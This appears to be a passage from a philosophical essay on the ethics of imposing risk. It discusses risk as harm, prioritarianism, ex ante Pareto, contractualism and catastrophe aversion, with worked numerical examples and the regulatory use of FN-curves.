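If a chance of harm is bad in itself, it should be bad even when no harm results. Suppose a drunk driver takes a bend on the wrong side of the road while a woman is walking home with headphones on. He has a 1 in 100 chance of killing her. He misses, and neither of them learns how close he came. Beforehand, the drive is wrong on expected-value grounds, because it involves 0.01 expected deaths for no good reason. It is harder to say whether the outcome is any worse than if a sober driver had gone past.

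Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that risk is itself a harm. In her view, being at low risk is part of a person's basic welfare, so the walker is worse off for having been in danger even though the danger passed. Stephen Perry had already rejected this kind of view in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* discusses a popular definition of harm as a setback to someone's interests. On this definition, it's hard to say which of the walker's interests the driver set back, since she gets home at the same time and in the same health as she would have anyway.

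The meaning of "a 1 in 100 chance" is also unclear. It could be a frequency, which depends on how one classifies the event. Drunk drivers on that bend might hit one walker in a hundred, while drunk former rally drivers hit one in a thousand. If this driver belongs to both groups, it is not obvious how much he harmed her. The chance could instead be a degree of belief, but then the size of the harm would depend on what somebody happened to think. Bradley and Stefánsson use "chance" for whatever probability ought to guide a decision-maker who knows it. That makes sense for judging the driver's decision, but less sense for measuring the walker's welfare. Thomas Rowe concluded in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021) that neither sort of risk can interfere with a person's interests in the way a harm must. Kritika Maheshwari argued the same year, in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*,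 that risks harm people only through effects such as distress, and this walker felt none.

John Oberdiek argues instead, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), that the driver reduced the walker's autonomy by taking away a safe option. Someone who sets a trap on a path leaves other people with fewer safe routes, even if nobody steps in it. For a few seconds, the walker likewise had no safe way to continue along the road. But this explanation also depends on what makes an option unsafe. If the car's path was already fixed and would miss her, every step she took was in one sense safe. Tom Parr and Adam Slavny raise this objection to both the harm view and the autonomy view in *What's Wrong with Risk?* (2019). They suggest that the reasons against risking an act come from the reasons against the act itself.

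Adriana Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) covers a narrower set of risks, those that people intentionally impose on others without their consent. Placani argues that imposing such a risk can wrong the victim, by denying her status as a person, and also harm her, by setting back her interest in being treated with dignity. This would explain why it matters that the risk to the walker came from a driver. If a loose boulder had rolled past her with the same 1 in 100 chance of killing her, and she had never noticed, few people would think anything bad had happened to her. But if the chance itself were the harm, the boulder would have harmed her as much as the driver did.

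The comparison with the boulder suggests that the driver wronged the walker without harming her, except perhaps in Placani's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty describes a similar verdict that a deontologist might reach: even in hindsight, a reckless act that luckily hurts nobody is not equivalent to one that was certain to be harmless, because the agent may have violated the other person's rights. A consequentialist can count such a wrong as part of the outcome, but must give it its own weight. With a k of 1, the extra penalty for the walker's danger is only 0.0001 of a death, a hundredth of the expected deaths that the ordinary calculation already counts. A penalty designed for cases where one person bears a 0.9 risk will be close to zero for most reckless driving.

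The rescuer at the two clouds doesn't need to believe that every unrealised chance is a harm either. She can say that what matters is how danger is distributed among people who could share it, just as the kidney case is about how the doctors distribute a chance of treatment. That question doesn't arise in the boulder case, because nobody else could have borne part of the walker's danger.

### Does the theory forbid anything?

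The most serious worry about valuing chances is that it makes consequentialism too easy to satisfy. Any method of scoring prospects with known chances, however strange, can be turned into a way of valuing outcomes. If every outcome that results from a prospect is given a value equal to that prospect's score, the prospect's expected value is an average of identical numbers and so equals the score. A decision-maker who thinks it noble to concentrate danger on one person, or who prefers to impose risks on Tuesdays, can therefore describe herself as maximising expected value. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that their theory may be too permissive without further constraints, which they leave for another occasion.

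Stefánsson and Bradley reject the expected-value formula only for known chances. They still average over a person's own uncertainty, so someone who doesn't know which of two lotteries she faces can't value her situation above the better one or below the worse one. This only makes her judgments consistent and doesn't tell her which risks are acceptable.

Ordinary consequentialism is also empty without an account of what is good, and hardly anyone thinks that refutes it. Valuing chances likewise requires an account of which chances are bad and how bad they are. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* defends one such principle: when two people are in unequal danger and are otherwise alike, it is better to reduce the risk to the one in greater danger. The principle rules out a preference for concentrating danger. In the version of the gas leak where exactly one person dies whatever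 happens, applying the principle repeatedly to small, equal changes in risk implies that spreading the danger over the 10,000 neighbours is better than sending the repairman to certain death.

The principle doesn't settle the case of the two clouds, where protecting the man prevents slightly fewer expected deaths. It implies that reducing a large danger does more good than reducing a small one by the same amount, but not how much more. The rescuer still has to decide how many extra expected deaths she would accept to spare one person a 0.9 chance of dying, and she can do that only by thinking about risks.

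## Judging a risk by each person's own prospects

The rescuer at the two clouds can also reason one person at a time. She first works out how good or bad the whole gamble is for each person, then compares or combines these individual prospects, rather than valuing each complete outcome and then averaging. This ex ante method lets her take into account that the man's danger is 90 times anyone else's without having to count an unrealised danger as a harm.

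For a utilitarian, the order of the steps makes no difference, because adding up people's averages gives the same number as averaging the totals. The order does matter to prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines their view by a formula for ranking outcomes, which applies a function to each person's wellbeing and adds up the results. The function always rises, but more and more slowly, as the square root does. Under risk, a prioritarian has to choose whether to apply the function to people's prospects or to the wellbeing they end up with.

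Suppose Eva and Nils can either have 4 units of welfare each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 units and the other nothing.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No toss | Eva 4, Nils 4 | Eva 4, Nils 4 | 4 |
| Toss | Eva 9, Nils 0 | Eva 0, Nils 9 | 4.5 |

*Ex ante prioritarianism* takes the square root of each person's prospect. The toss scores √4.5 + √4.5 ≈ 4.24 and the sure thing scores √4 + √4 = 4, so the toss is better. *Ex post prioritarianism* takes the square root of each person's final result, then averages over heads and tails. The toss scores √9 + √0 = 3 however the coin lands and the sure thing still scores 4, so the sure thing is better.

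The ex ante version has attractive implications for the gas leak. Let survival be worth 1 to each person and death 0. Sending the repairman in lowers his contribution to the sum from 1 to √0.1, a loss of about 0.68. Releasing the gas lowers each neighbour's contribution by only 0.0005, but the total loss over 10,000 neighbours is about 5, so he should go in. In Hansson's later version, a hundred people with a 0.01 risk each lose about 0.50 in total, less than the repairman's 0.68, so it is better to spread the danger. For the same reason, the rescuer should protect the man from the cloud. Because everyone who dies in this example ends up equally badly off, ex post prioritarians just count expected deaths and can't draw this distinction.

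Ex ante prioritarians have to give up the derivation principle. If Eva received the 9 units without a toss, the outcome would be exactly as good as either result of the toss, but the score would be 3 instead of 4.24, because Nils would have no chance of receiving anything. Ex ante prioritarians therefore agree with Diamond about the kidney, but they can still calculate the value of a risk from the probabilities and from how each person would fare in each outcome.

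### Better for everyone

The toss gives both Eva and Nils a better prospect, so anyone who rejects it violates ex ante Pareto. Replacing the square root with another function wouldn't help. If utility measures welfare, Harsanyi's theorem implies that nobody can accept ex ante Pareto, rank overall prospects by expected utility and also give priority to the worse off.

Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *Prioritarianism for prospects* (2002) that prioritarians should give up ex ante Pareto. On his reading, the extra weight for the worse off belongs to moral evaluation and not to prudence. The toss is therefore better for Eva, at 4.5 against 4, because how good it is for her is a prudential question. A gamble can thus be better for each person and still be morally worse.

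This is easier to accept for two people than for one. Suppose a choice between 4 units for certain and an even chance of 9 or nothing affects only Eva. Ex post prioritarianism favours the 4 units, because √4 is 2 and the average of √9 and √0 is 1.5. But the gamble is better for Eva, so it is hard to see for whose sake anyone should refuse it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, used a one-person case to object that the priority view treats a conflict between one person's possible fates like a conflict between different people. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, rejects their argument. A prioritarian can also appeal to Rabinowicz's distinction, but it shows only that the prioritarian verdict is consistent.

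In *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, Ord (2015) adds that prioritarianism can favour an act that increases inequality, lowers total wellbeing and gives everyone a worse prospect. For example, if a coin toss gives Eva and Nils either 9 units each or nothing, the gamble scores 3 ex post under the square-root formula. A coin toss that gives one of them 5 units and the other 3 scores about 3.97, so ex post prioritarianism ranks it higher, even though it guarantees inequality and lowers each person's expected welfare from 4.5 to 4.

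Ex ante prioritarians avoid these results but have trouble with choices that come in stages. Suppose they choose the original toss, the coin lands heads, and they can still switch to 4 units each before anybody receives anything. Eva's prospect is now 9 and Nils's is 0, which scores 3, so they should switch. They should also switch after tails. Applying the method at every stage therefore gives both people 4 units, although tossing the coin and keeping to the result would have given each of them a better prospect.

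She could resolve at the start to stick to it. But once the coin has landed heads, this means knowingly leaving Nils with nothing when she could give him 4 units and Eva would lose 5. It is strange for someone who gives priority to the worse off to do that because of odds that no longer apply.

### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that ex ante Pareto can conflict with a basic principle of rationality. They use the example of breast cancer screening. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force judged that the expected harms of routine mammograms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman aged 40 to 49, and recommended against them. Under this policy, each woman had a slightly better prospect, but more women would die early of cancers found too late.

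They build their argument on a simpler case. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will go blind unless Teresa, a stranger, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one boy with full sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get either result. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so it is better by ex ante Pareto.

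1. If Teresa knew that the second medicine would save Adam's sight, she should choose the first, because the 0.15 that Bill gains from it matters more than the 0.2 that Adam loses.
2. If she knew that the second medicine would save Bill's sight, she should choose the first for the same reason.
3. When someone knows that she would rightly prefer one option whatever she learned, she should prefer it now.
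4. So Teresa should choose the first medicine.

A utilitarian will deny step 1, since the second medicine has the higher total. Step 3 is hard to reject for anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2, and it requires less than the full set of expected utility axioms.

Teresa might defend the second medicine by saying that each boy's guardian would choose it for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians would agree only because they don't know which boy will lose. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose and his guardian didn't know, she couldn't justify the choice to Bill by citing his guardian's agreement. And she already knows that the two guardians would disagree if they were fully informed.

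The argument doesn't apply when only one person is affected, or when everyone wins or loses together, because full information would then sometimes favour the gamble. So Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can reject the toss between Eva and Nils and still let Eva gamble when only she is affected. This combination fits most people's judgments better than either form of prioritarianism.

A defender of the toss can object that steps 1 and 2 leave out the even chance of full sight that the losing boy had. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't decide whether such a chance makes the result fairer. If it does, Teresa can count it as part of the outcome, as Broome did with the kidney. If it also makes up for enough of the inequality, she can choose the second medicine without violating step 3. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's case against ex ante Pareto therefore depends on how much a lost chance is worth, which Diamond's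 critics and defenders were already debating.

### The same person under two names

Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that the principle isn't even well defined, because a person's prospects depend on how we refer to them.

Penelope, a doctor, has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late, but she has no idea which of them is Alice and which is Belinda. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0.

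| Patients described as | Full dose to the first arrival | Half a dose each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice and Belinda | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Ms Smith and Ms Jones | 10 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

Giving the first arrival a full dose is better for Alice and for Belinda, but worse for Ms Jones, who is one of them.

The problem is widespread because anyone who is uncertain about anything can coin more names. For example, we can call whoever wins the toss between Eva and Nils "Winner" and the other person "Loser", and Loser has a very poor prospect. Mahtani rejects settling on one favoured set of names, because choosing it would itself be a moral decision, and ex ante Pareto was supposed to require only concern for each person.

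The first of two repairs she considers is to count an option as better for everyone if it is better under *some* set of names, but this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. If there are six people and a rolled die whose result we haven't seen, we can use the die to coin six names, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. The expected welfare of the person each name refers to is then a sixth of the total, so whichever option has the larger total expected welfare is better under all six names.

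Mahtani prefers to require that the option be better under *every* set of names. The principle then applies to very few realistic cases except those in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose Martha can have 4 units for certain or toss a fair coin for 9 on heads and nothing on tails, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble seems better for her and no worse for him. But the person described as "Neil if heads, Martha if tails" has an expected 7.5 units with the gamble and 9.5 without it, so the repaired principle doesn't favour the gamble. The principle still counts against ex post prioritarians, who reject the shared gamble in which both people get 9 or both get nothing.

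Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the repair is too strong. If half a dose does almost no good, Penelope should surely toss a coin for the whole dose, and one natural reason is that this gives both patients a better prospect. Under the repaired principle, this reason no longer applies once someone calls the eventual loser "Ms Unlucky". Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that the principle fails to apply in cases where one would expect it to, but argues that the original version is incoherent and so can't be kept. Bovens's example suggests that some names matter more than others, but neither paper gives a rule for telling which.

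### The strongest complaint

Some non-consequentialists also start from individual prospects but refuse to add them up. In T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. As Fried explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, only individuals' complaints count, and Scanlon compares them in pairs, regardless of how many people share them. One person's death therefore outweighs any number of headaches.

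*Ex ante contractualists*, including Aaron James and Johann Frick, measure each person's complaint by that person's own prospects. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, calls Frick's 2015 account the best worked-out extension of Scanlon's theory to risk. In Rüger's summary, we should act on principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, and a claim's strength depends on the policy's expected value for the person who holds the claim.

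This test rules out sending the repairman in to fix the gas leak, because his complaint concerns a 0.9 chance of death and no neighbour can complain of more than a 0.001 chance. Hansson thinks the decision-maker *may* refuse to send him, but the test implies that she must. The test would give the same answer if there were a million neighbours and about 1,000 of them would die without the repair. Huemer made much the same objection to limits on each person's risk.

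Mahtani's point is a problem here too. If the neighbours' fates are independent, the gas will almost certainly kill at least one of them. We can use "the most susceptible neighbour" to mean whoever will die if anybody does. Under that description, that person has a worse prospect than the repairman, so the verdict reverses.

Contractualists have a good reason to look at prospects anyway, because they want to permit ordinary life. Suppose a vaccine spares each of 10 million people a week of illness and has a one in a million chance of killing each of them. Many people would accept that risk for themselves. Yet the vaccine will probably kill about ten people and is almost certain to kill somebody. Ex post contractualists, who measure complaints by how people actually end up, must then justify a death by the week of illness that others avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on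 uncertainty describes this conflict as what divides them from contractualists who look at prospects.

Fried thinks neither camp can solve the problem, because the ex ante standpoint "proves too little" and the ex post standpoint proves "too much". People who know only their prospects will mostly prefer whatever has the best expected results for them. When risks fall evenly, adding up everyone's costs and benefits would recommend roughly the same thing, so contractualism loses its distinctive content. People who know their fates will reject almost every principle that permits risky conduct, because anyone who knows that a new bridge will kill them will object to building it. Fried allows for exceptions to the first charge when the risks are known to fall unevenly. The gas leak is such a case, and the ex ante test disagrees with expected value there as sharply as it could.

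### Identified and statistical victims

Suppose a health service can either treat Maria, who will certainly die without treatment, or protect 100,000 people who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Maria is an *identified* victim. The roughly 100 people who will die if the service treats her are *statistical* victims, because nobody can yet tell who they are. Ex ante contractualism favours treating Maria, because someone facing certain death has a stronger complaint than someone facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of it.

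The usual objection is that the hundred will die just as Maria would have, and that their complaints look small only because the officials don't know who will die. A defender can answer that each of the 100,000 gives up only a small chance of survival, and that the officials owe their justification to those people, not to an abstract "whoever dies". Mahtani's problem makes this answer harder to give, because "whoever dies" does refer to particular people.

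*One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) defends a version of contractualism that discounts complaints only for *objective* risk. On this view, if 100 of the 100,000 people already carry an undetected defect that will kill them, each of those 100 has a complaint as strong as Maria's, even though nobody knows their names. If the deaths depend on events that are still a matter of chance, everyone's complaint is small. The distinction is attractive, and it probably eases Mahtani's problem too, since a person's physical chance of dying shouldn't change with her name. But if the world is deterministic, nothing is a matter of chance in this sense, so everyone who will die is already doomed, and the view has the same trouble with vaccines as the ex post version. Officials also seldom know which kind of case they are facing.

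Rüger prefers an ex post rule that compares the *expected strongest complaint* against each option. In the gas leak, the strongest complaint against sending the repairman in is his death, with a probability of 0.9. The strongest complaint against releasing the gas is the death of at least one neighbour, which is almost certain, so he should go. In Hansson's later version, the chance that at least one of the hundred dies is about 63%, so it is better to spread the danger. Ex ante prioritarianism gave the same verdicts, but for different reasons, because under Rüger's rule ten deaths count for no more than one. Ignoring the number of deaths is a serious defect in the health service's choice, where the two complaints are practically equal and a hundred lives are at stake on one side. Elsewhere in the thesis, Rüger chooses the option with the best outcome if nobody has a much stronger claim than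 everyone else, which would favour protecting the 100,000.

### What a good prospect shows about consent

If a risk is to someone's advantage, it is reasonable to think she would agree to it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve define expected utility so that an option has more of it for a person just when someone deliberating calmly and solely about her interests would choose it for her. A good prospect is thus evidence of *hypothetical* consent, though people also differ in how much danger they will accept for a given gain. It is less clear that such consent makes it all right to impose the risk on her.

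Actual consent is something a person does, and she can consent to a risk that is bad for her or refuse one that is good for her. A repairman may volunteer despite terrible prospects, and a patient may refuse an operation that offers her excellent ones, in which case the surgeon still must not operate. Whether a risk is good for the person exposed to it matters most when nobody can ask her, as when a patient is unconscious. It can also help to justify a policy that affects too many people to ask, but the justification is then that the policy is good for them, and describing this as consent doesn't strengthen it.

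Agreement doesn't always show that a risk is advantageous, either. Two men who agree to a duel may each expect to win, but they can't both be right, and a bystander has no reason to conclude that the duel is good for either of them. Mahtani avoids this problem by calculating everyone's prospects from the decision-maker's probabilities rather than their own, which moves the principle even further from what people have actually agreed to.

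What someone would agree to also depends on when we imagine asking. Suppose all 10,001 people in the gas leak had met beforehand, each with an equal chance of being the repairman. A rule of sending him in would give each of them about a 1 in 11,000 chance of death, against about 1 in 1,000 under a rule of releasing the gas. Everybody, including an ex ante contractualist, would choose the first rule. Once they know who the repairman is, the same test rules out sending him. Nothing about the gas has changed, so anyone who judges risks by individual prospects has to explain why one moment counts and the other doesn't. If the repairman really took part in such a meeting, or accepted the duty when he took the job, what he did provides an explanation, but an imaginary meeting doesn't.

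Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa would have to give Adam and Bill the riskier medicine even if they were adults and asked for it. They argue that the request would be imperfectly informed. They also argue that respect for autonomy requires deferring to people only on choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. The first reason seems too strong, because patients validly consent to operations whose results nobody can know. They are consenting to a chance. The second reason works for Teresa, who is giving away something of her own, but it doesn't extend to a factory's neighbours, whose own health is at stake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their imagined cases don't involve imposing harm. They also accept that if Adam and Bill had appointed Teresa as their agent, she might well have good reason to do what both wanted.

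A person can also withdraw consent, at least if he hasn't bound himself. If a volunteer changes his mind at the door of the machine room, anyone who then sends him in is forcing him. But his chance of dying inside hasn't changed, so every method based only on prospects gives the same answer as before.

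## Equal individual risk against avoiding catastrophes

Methods based only on individual prospects also leave out how many people might die together. Hansson's 200 divers have the same individual prospects whether or not they share an air supply, but only the shared supply has any real chance of killing them all. Hansson thinks it can be reasonable to be especially cautious about large disasters. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, he treats this as a separate objection to expected value from the one about fairness, and illustrates each with a pair of options.

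In the disaster pair, one option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person and the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so expected value favours risking the fifty, but Hansson thinks someone may reasonably prefer to risk the single death. The fairness pair is the later version of the gas leak, where he thinks someone may reasonably choose to expose a hundred people to a risk of 0.01 each rather than one person to a risk of 0.9.

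Spreading the danger, however, makes multiple deaths more likely. If the hundred people's fates are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will die, while the other option can't kill more than one person. Suppose a planner counts an accident that kills d people as d^γ units of harm, so that γ = 1 gives ordinary expected deaths. To share Hansson's caution in the disaster pair, she needs a γ above about 1.18, because 50^γ has to exceed 100. To spread the danger in the fairness pair, she needs a γ below about 0.81, so no single value of γ supports both choices.

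### Keeney's theorem

Ralph Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that this conflict arises more generally. His planner maximises expected utility, cares only about the number of deaths, and faces independent risks. We can derive the result for Ann and Ben, the two divers from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, by comparing four ways of equipping them.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
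| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben gets a tank known to be faulty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two tanks that fail independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss for the faulty tank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One shared supply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the utilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths. If the planner prefers the independent tanks to giving Ben the faulty one, because they make the risks equal, then

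¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), and so u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

A catastrophe-averse planner prefers one certain death to an even chance of two deaths or none. This requires u(1) > ½u(0) + ½u(2), or 2u(1) > u(0) + u(2), which is the reverse of the inequality required by a preference for equal individual risk.

The same reasoning covers smaller inequalities. If Ann and Ben have independent risks p and q, the chance that both die is p × q, and moving the two risks closer together without changing their sum always raises that product. Risks of 0.5 and 0.1 give a 5% chance of two deaths, while risks of 0.3 each give 9%. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that for any number of people with independent risks, making two people's risks more equal in this way spreads out the distribution of the death toll.

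A planner could satisfy both of Hansson's pairs with a more complicated curve, where the second and third deaths count for less than the first but the fiftieth counts for much more. She would then favour equal risks when few people might die and oppose them when many might. That position is hard to defend as a view about fairness.

### Independence and correlation

The coin toss and the shared supply show that Keeney's planner doesn't really care about equality. She is indifferent between tossing for the faulty tank and giving it to Ben, since exactly one diver dies either way. She also prefers the shared supply to the toss, although each diver's risk is 0.5 in both. She likes a wide spread of possible death tolls, which goes along with equal risks only because the risks are independent.

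Independence is an unrealistic assumption for hurricanes and large industrial accidents, which endanger many people at once. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A planner then makes each risk 3/8. If the risks remain independent, the chance that both die rises slightly, to 9/64. Without independence, it could be anything from zero, if the two never die together, to 3/8, if they always do. With a correlation of about −0.07, the chance stays at 1/8, so the planner equalizes the risks without making it more likely that both die.

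Someone who wants both equal risks and no catastrophes should therefore choose the toss for the faulty tank. She can't justify that choice by counting deaths alone, but she can if she also cares about who dies and how their risks are related. Broome's answer to Diamond's kidney case would let her count Ben's death after a fair toss as better than his death by decree. In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli evaluate the probabilities of the possible *sets* of people who die. These probabilities contain more information than either the individual risks or the death toll.

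*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses two cases about air travel that illustrate why the set might matter. The US President and Vice President travel separately so that one crash can't kill them both. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft to choose from, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If each takes a different one, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 3/4 chance of all surviving, and none of them will be bereaved. Each person's risk is 1/4 either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. A consequentialist can explain both verdicts by the effects of the deaths on the government and the family, without valuing the spread of death tolls for its own sake.

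### Scoring final distributions

Rheinberger and Treich compare several formulas that welfare economists use, and none of them ranks the toss above both alternatives. In the scores below, survival is 1 and death is 0, with square roots wherever a formula gives extra weight to the worse off. Higher scores are better.

| Formula | Shared supply | Toss for the faulty tank | Ben gets the faulty tank |
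| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe-sensitive | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The ex ante formula rewards equal chances but ignores whether people die together. The catastrophe-sensitive formula, due to Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber, does the reverse. In the version shown, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5, so an even chance of two survivors or none is worth less than one survivor for certain. Adding the two formulas would rank the toss first, at 2.41, ahead of the shared supply at 2.16 and giving Ben the faulty tank at 2. Fishburn and Straffin, in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989), describe similar earlier proposals, which treat deaths, equality of risk and equality of outcome as separate attributes.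 Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), objects that averaging an ex ante formula with an ex post one combines the drawbacks of both.

Fleurbaey prefers the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. The evaluator works this out for each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. If the evaluator averages square roots, 9 units for Eva and nothing for Nils is equivalent to 2.25 units each, since the average of 3 and 0 is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. The toss that gives only one of them 9 units therefore scores 2.25 and ranks below 4 units each for certain. A toss that gives both of them 9 units or both nothing scores 4.5 and ranks above it. These are the two verdicts that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve wanted to combine.

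Fleurbaey resolves the conflict by giving up catastrophe aversion. He argues that when everyone will share the same fate, the population is like a single person taking a risk, so the evaluator should follow the prospects that everyone shares. He suspects that avoiding catastrophes appeals to people mainly because a catastrophe for one generation could threaten the existence of the next. His framework already includes future generations in the population, so it would count that harm directly.

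Cass Sunstein's best-known example fits this diagnosis. He compares a 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. All three have 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would give priority to the danger of 200 million. He thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This is plausible, since the survivors would also lose most of their institutions. But expected value can include this extra harm, because it is part of how bad the outcome is. The example gives much less support to extra caution about fifty deaths.

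The equally distributed equivalent has its own drawback, because people whom a choice doesn't affect can change the scores. If 98 people are safe on shore, the shared supply scores 0.9802 and the toss 0.9801, so the clear preference for sharing nearly disappears. Fleurbaey acknowledges that an evaluator might even have to consider the welfare of the dead. For the same reason, his method gives nearly the same results as expected deaths when only a small part of the population is in danger. With square roots, it favours sending in the repairman, both in the original gas leak and in the version with a hundred neighbours.

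Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, find that when only life and death are at stake, an evaluator has somewhat more room to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together than Harsanyi's theorem allows in general.

### Frequency–number curves

Regulators usually handle the two concerns with separate limits. One limit caps the probability that any particular person is killed, which protects people in the repairman's position. The other applies to a *frequency–number curve*, or FN-curve, which shows for each number n how often per year a plant is expected to have an accident that kills n or more people. The plant passes if its whole curve stays on or below a line of the form

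F(n) ≤ C / n^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls a line with α = 1 "risk neutral", because accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times rarer. With α = 2 they have to be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch criterion for hazardous industrial sites uses this steeper line, so the frequency it tolerates falls with the square of the number of deaths.

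Keeney's conflict can arise when a plant's owners move danger from a few workers to many neighbours. This may bring every individual risk below the cap but push the FN-curve over the line. The limits then rule out both arrangements and give no way to tell which is worse. According to Rheinberger and Treich, regulators who use FN-lines typically discard the options that fail and compare costs and benefits only among those that pass.

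Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that the lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The decisions can be unreasonable because they depend only on where the curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most. For example, if the line is F(n) = 1/n, which is artificially lenient, a plant that has an accident once in ten years, always killing ten people, just touches the line and has one expected death a year. A plant whose curve follows the line from 1 death to 1,000 has about 7.5 expected deaths a year, but the two are equally tolerable by this test.

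The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two plants together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the same line. One plant has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Each plant is just tolerable. The limit for the pair should be the sum of the two limits, 2/n. A consistent test would find the pair just tolerable too, but the combined curve never rises above 55% of that limit. If both plants had accidents 50% more often, each would fail on its own, but their owners could get them approved by submitting them as one, because the combined curve would peak at 82.5% of the limit.

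Evans and Verlander would instead have the regulator assign a disutility to each size of accident and minimise the expected total. The totals for separate plants add, so merging them makes no difference. But if the regulator makes disutility rise faster than the number of deaths, to be catastrophe-averse, Keeney's theorem implies that she must sometimes prefer an unequal distribution of risk because it makes a large accident less likely.

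### Are people catastrophe-averse?

Most surveys count against the usual justification for a steep line, which is that the public minds one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 suggest that people accept or even prefer the more catastrophic option, three suggest catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. The questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so the answers are weak evidence about attitudes to the end of civilisation.

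Some of the clearest evidence concerns transport. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, and 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the opposite. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated a γ of 0.84, well below the 1.18 needed to share Hansson's caution about the fifty deaths. His participants said the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, but they tended to attribute rare large ones to chance. A Japanese study of nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion, perhaps because people dread a nuclear disaster and have little control over it.

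Wording can also reverse the results. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22% did. When James Druckman later stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

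Several of the studies can't separate a tolerance for catastrophes from a liking for equality. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one chose equal risks. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal independent risks spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the difference in spread is tiny (a variance of 9 for equal risks against 8.75 for unequal ones) and the difference in fairness is obvious, so people were much more likely responding to the fairness.

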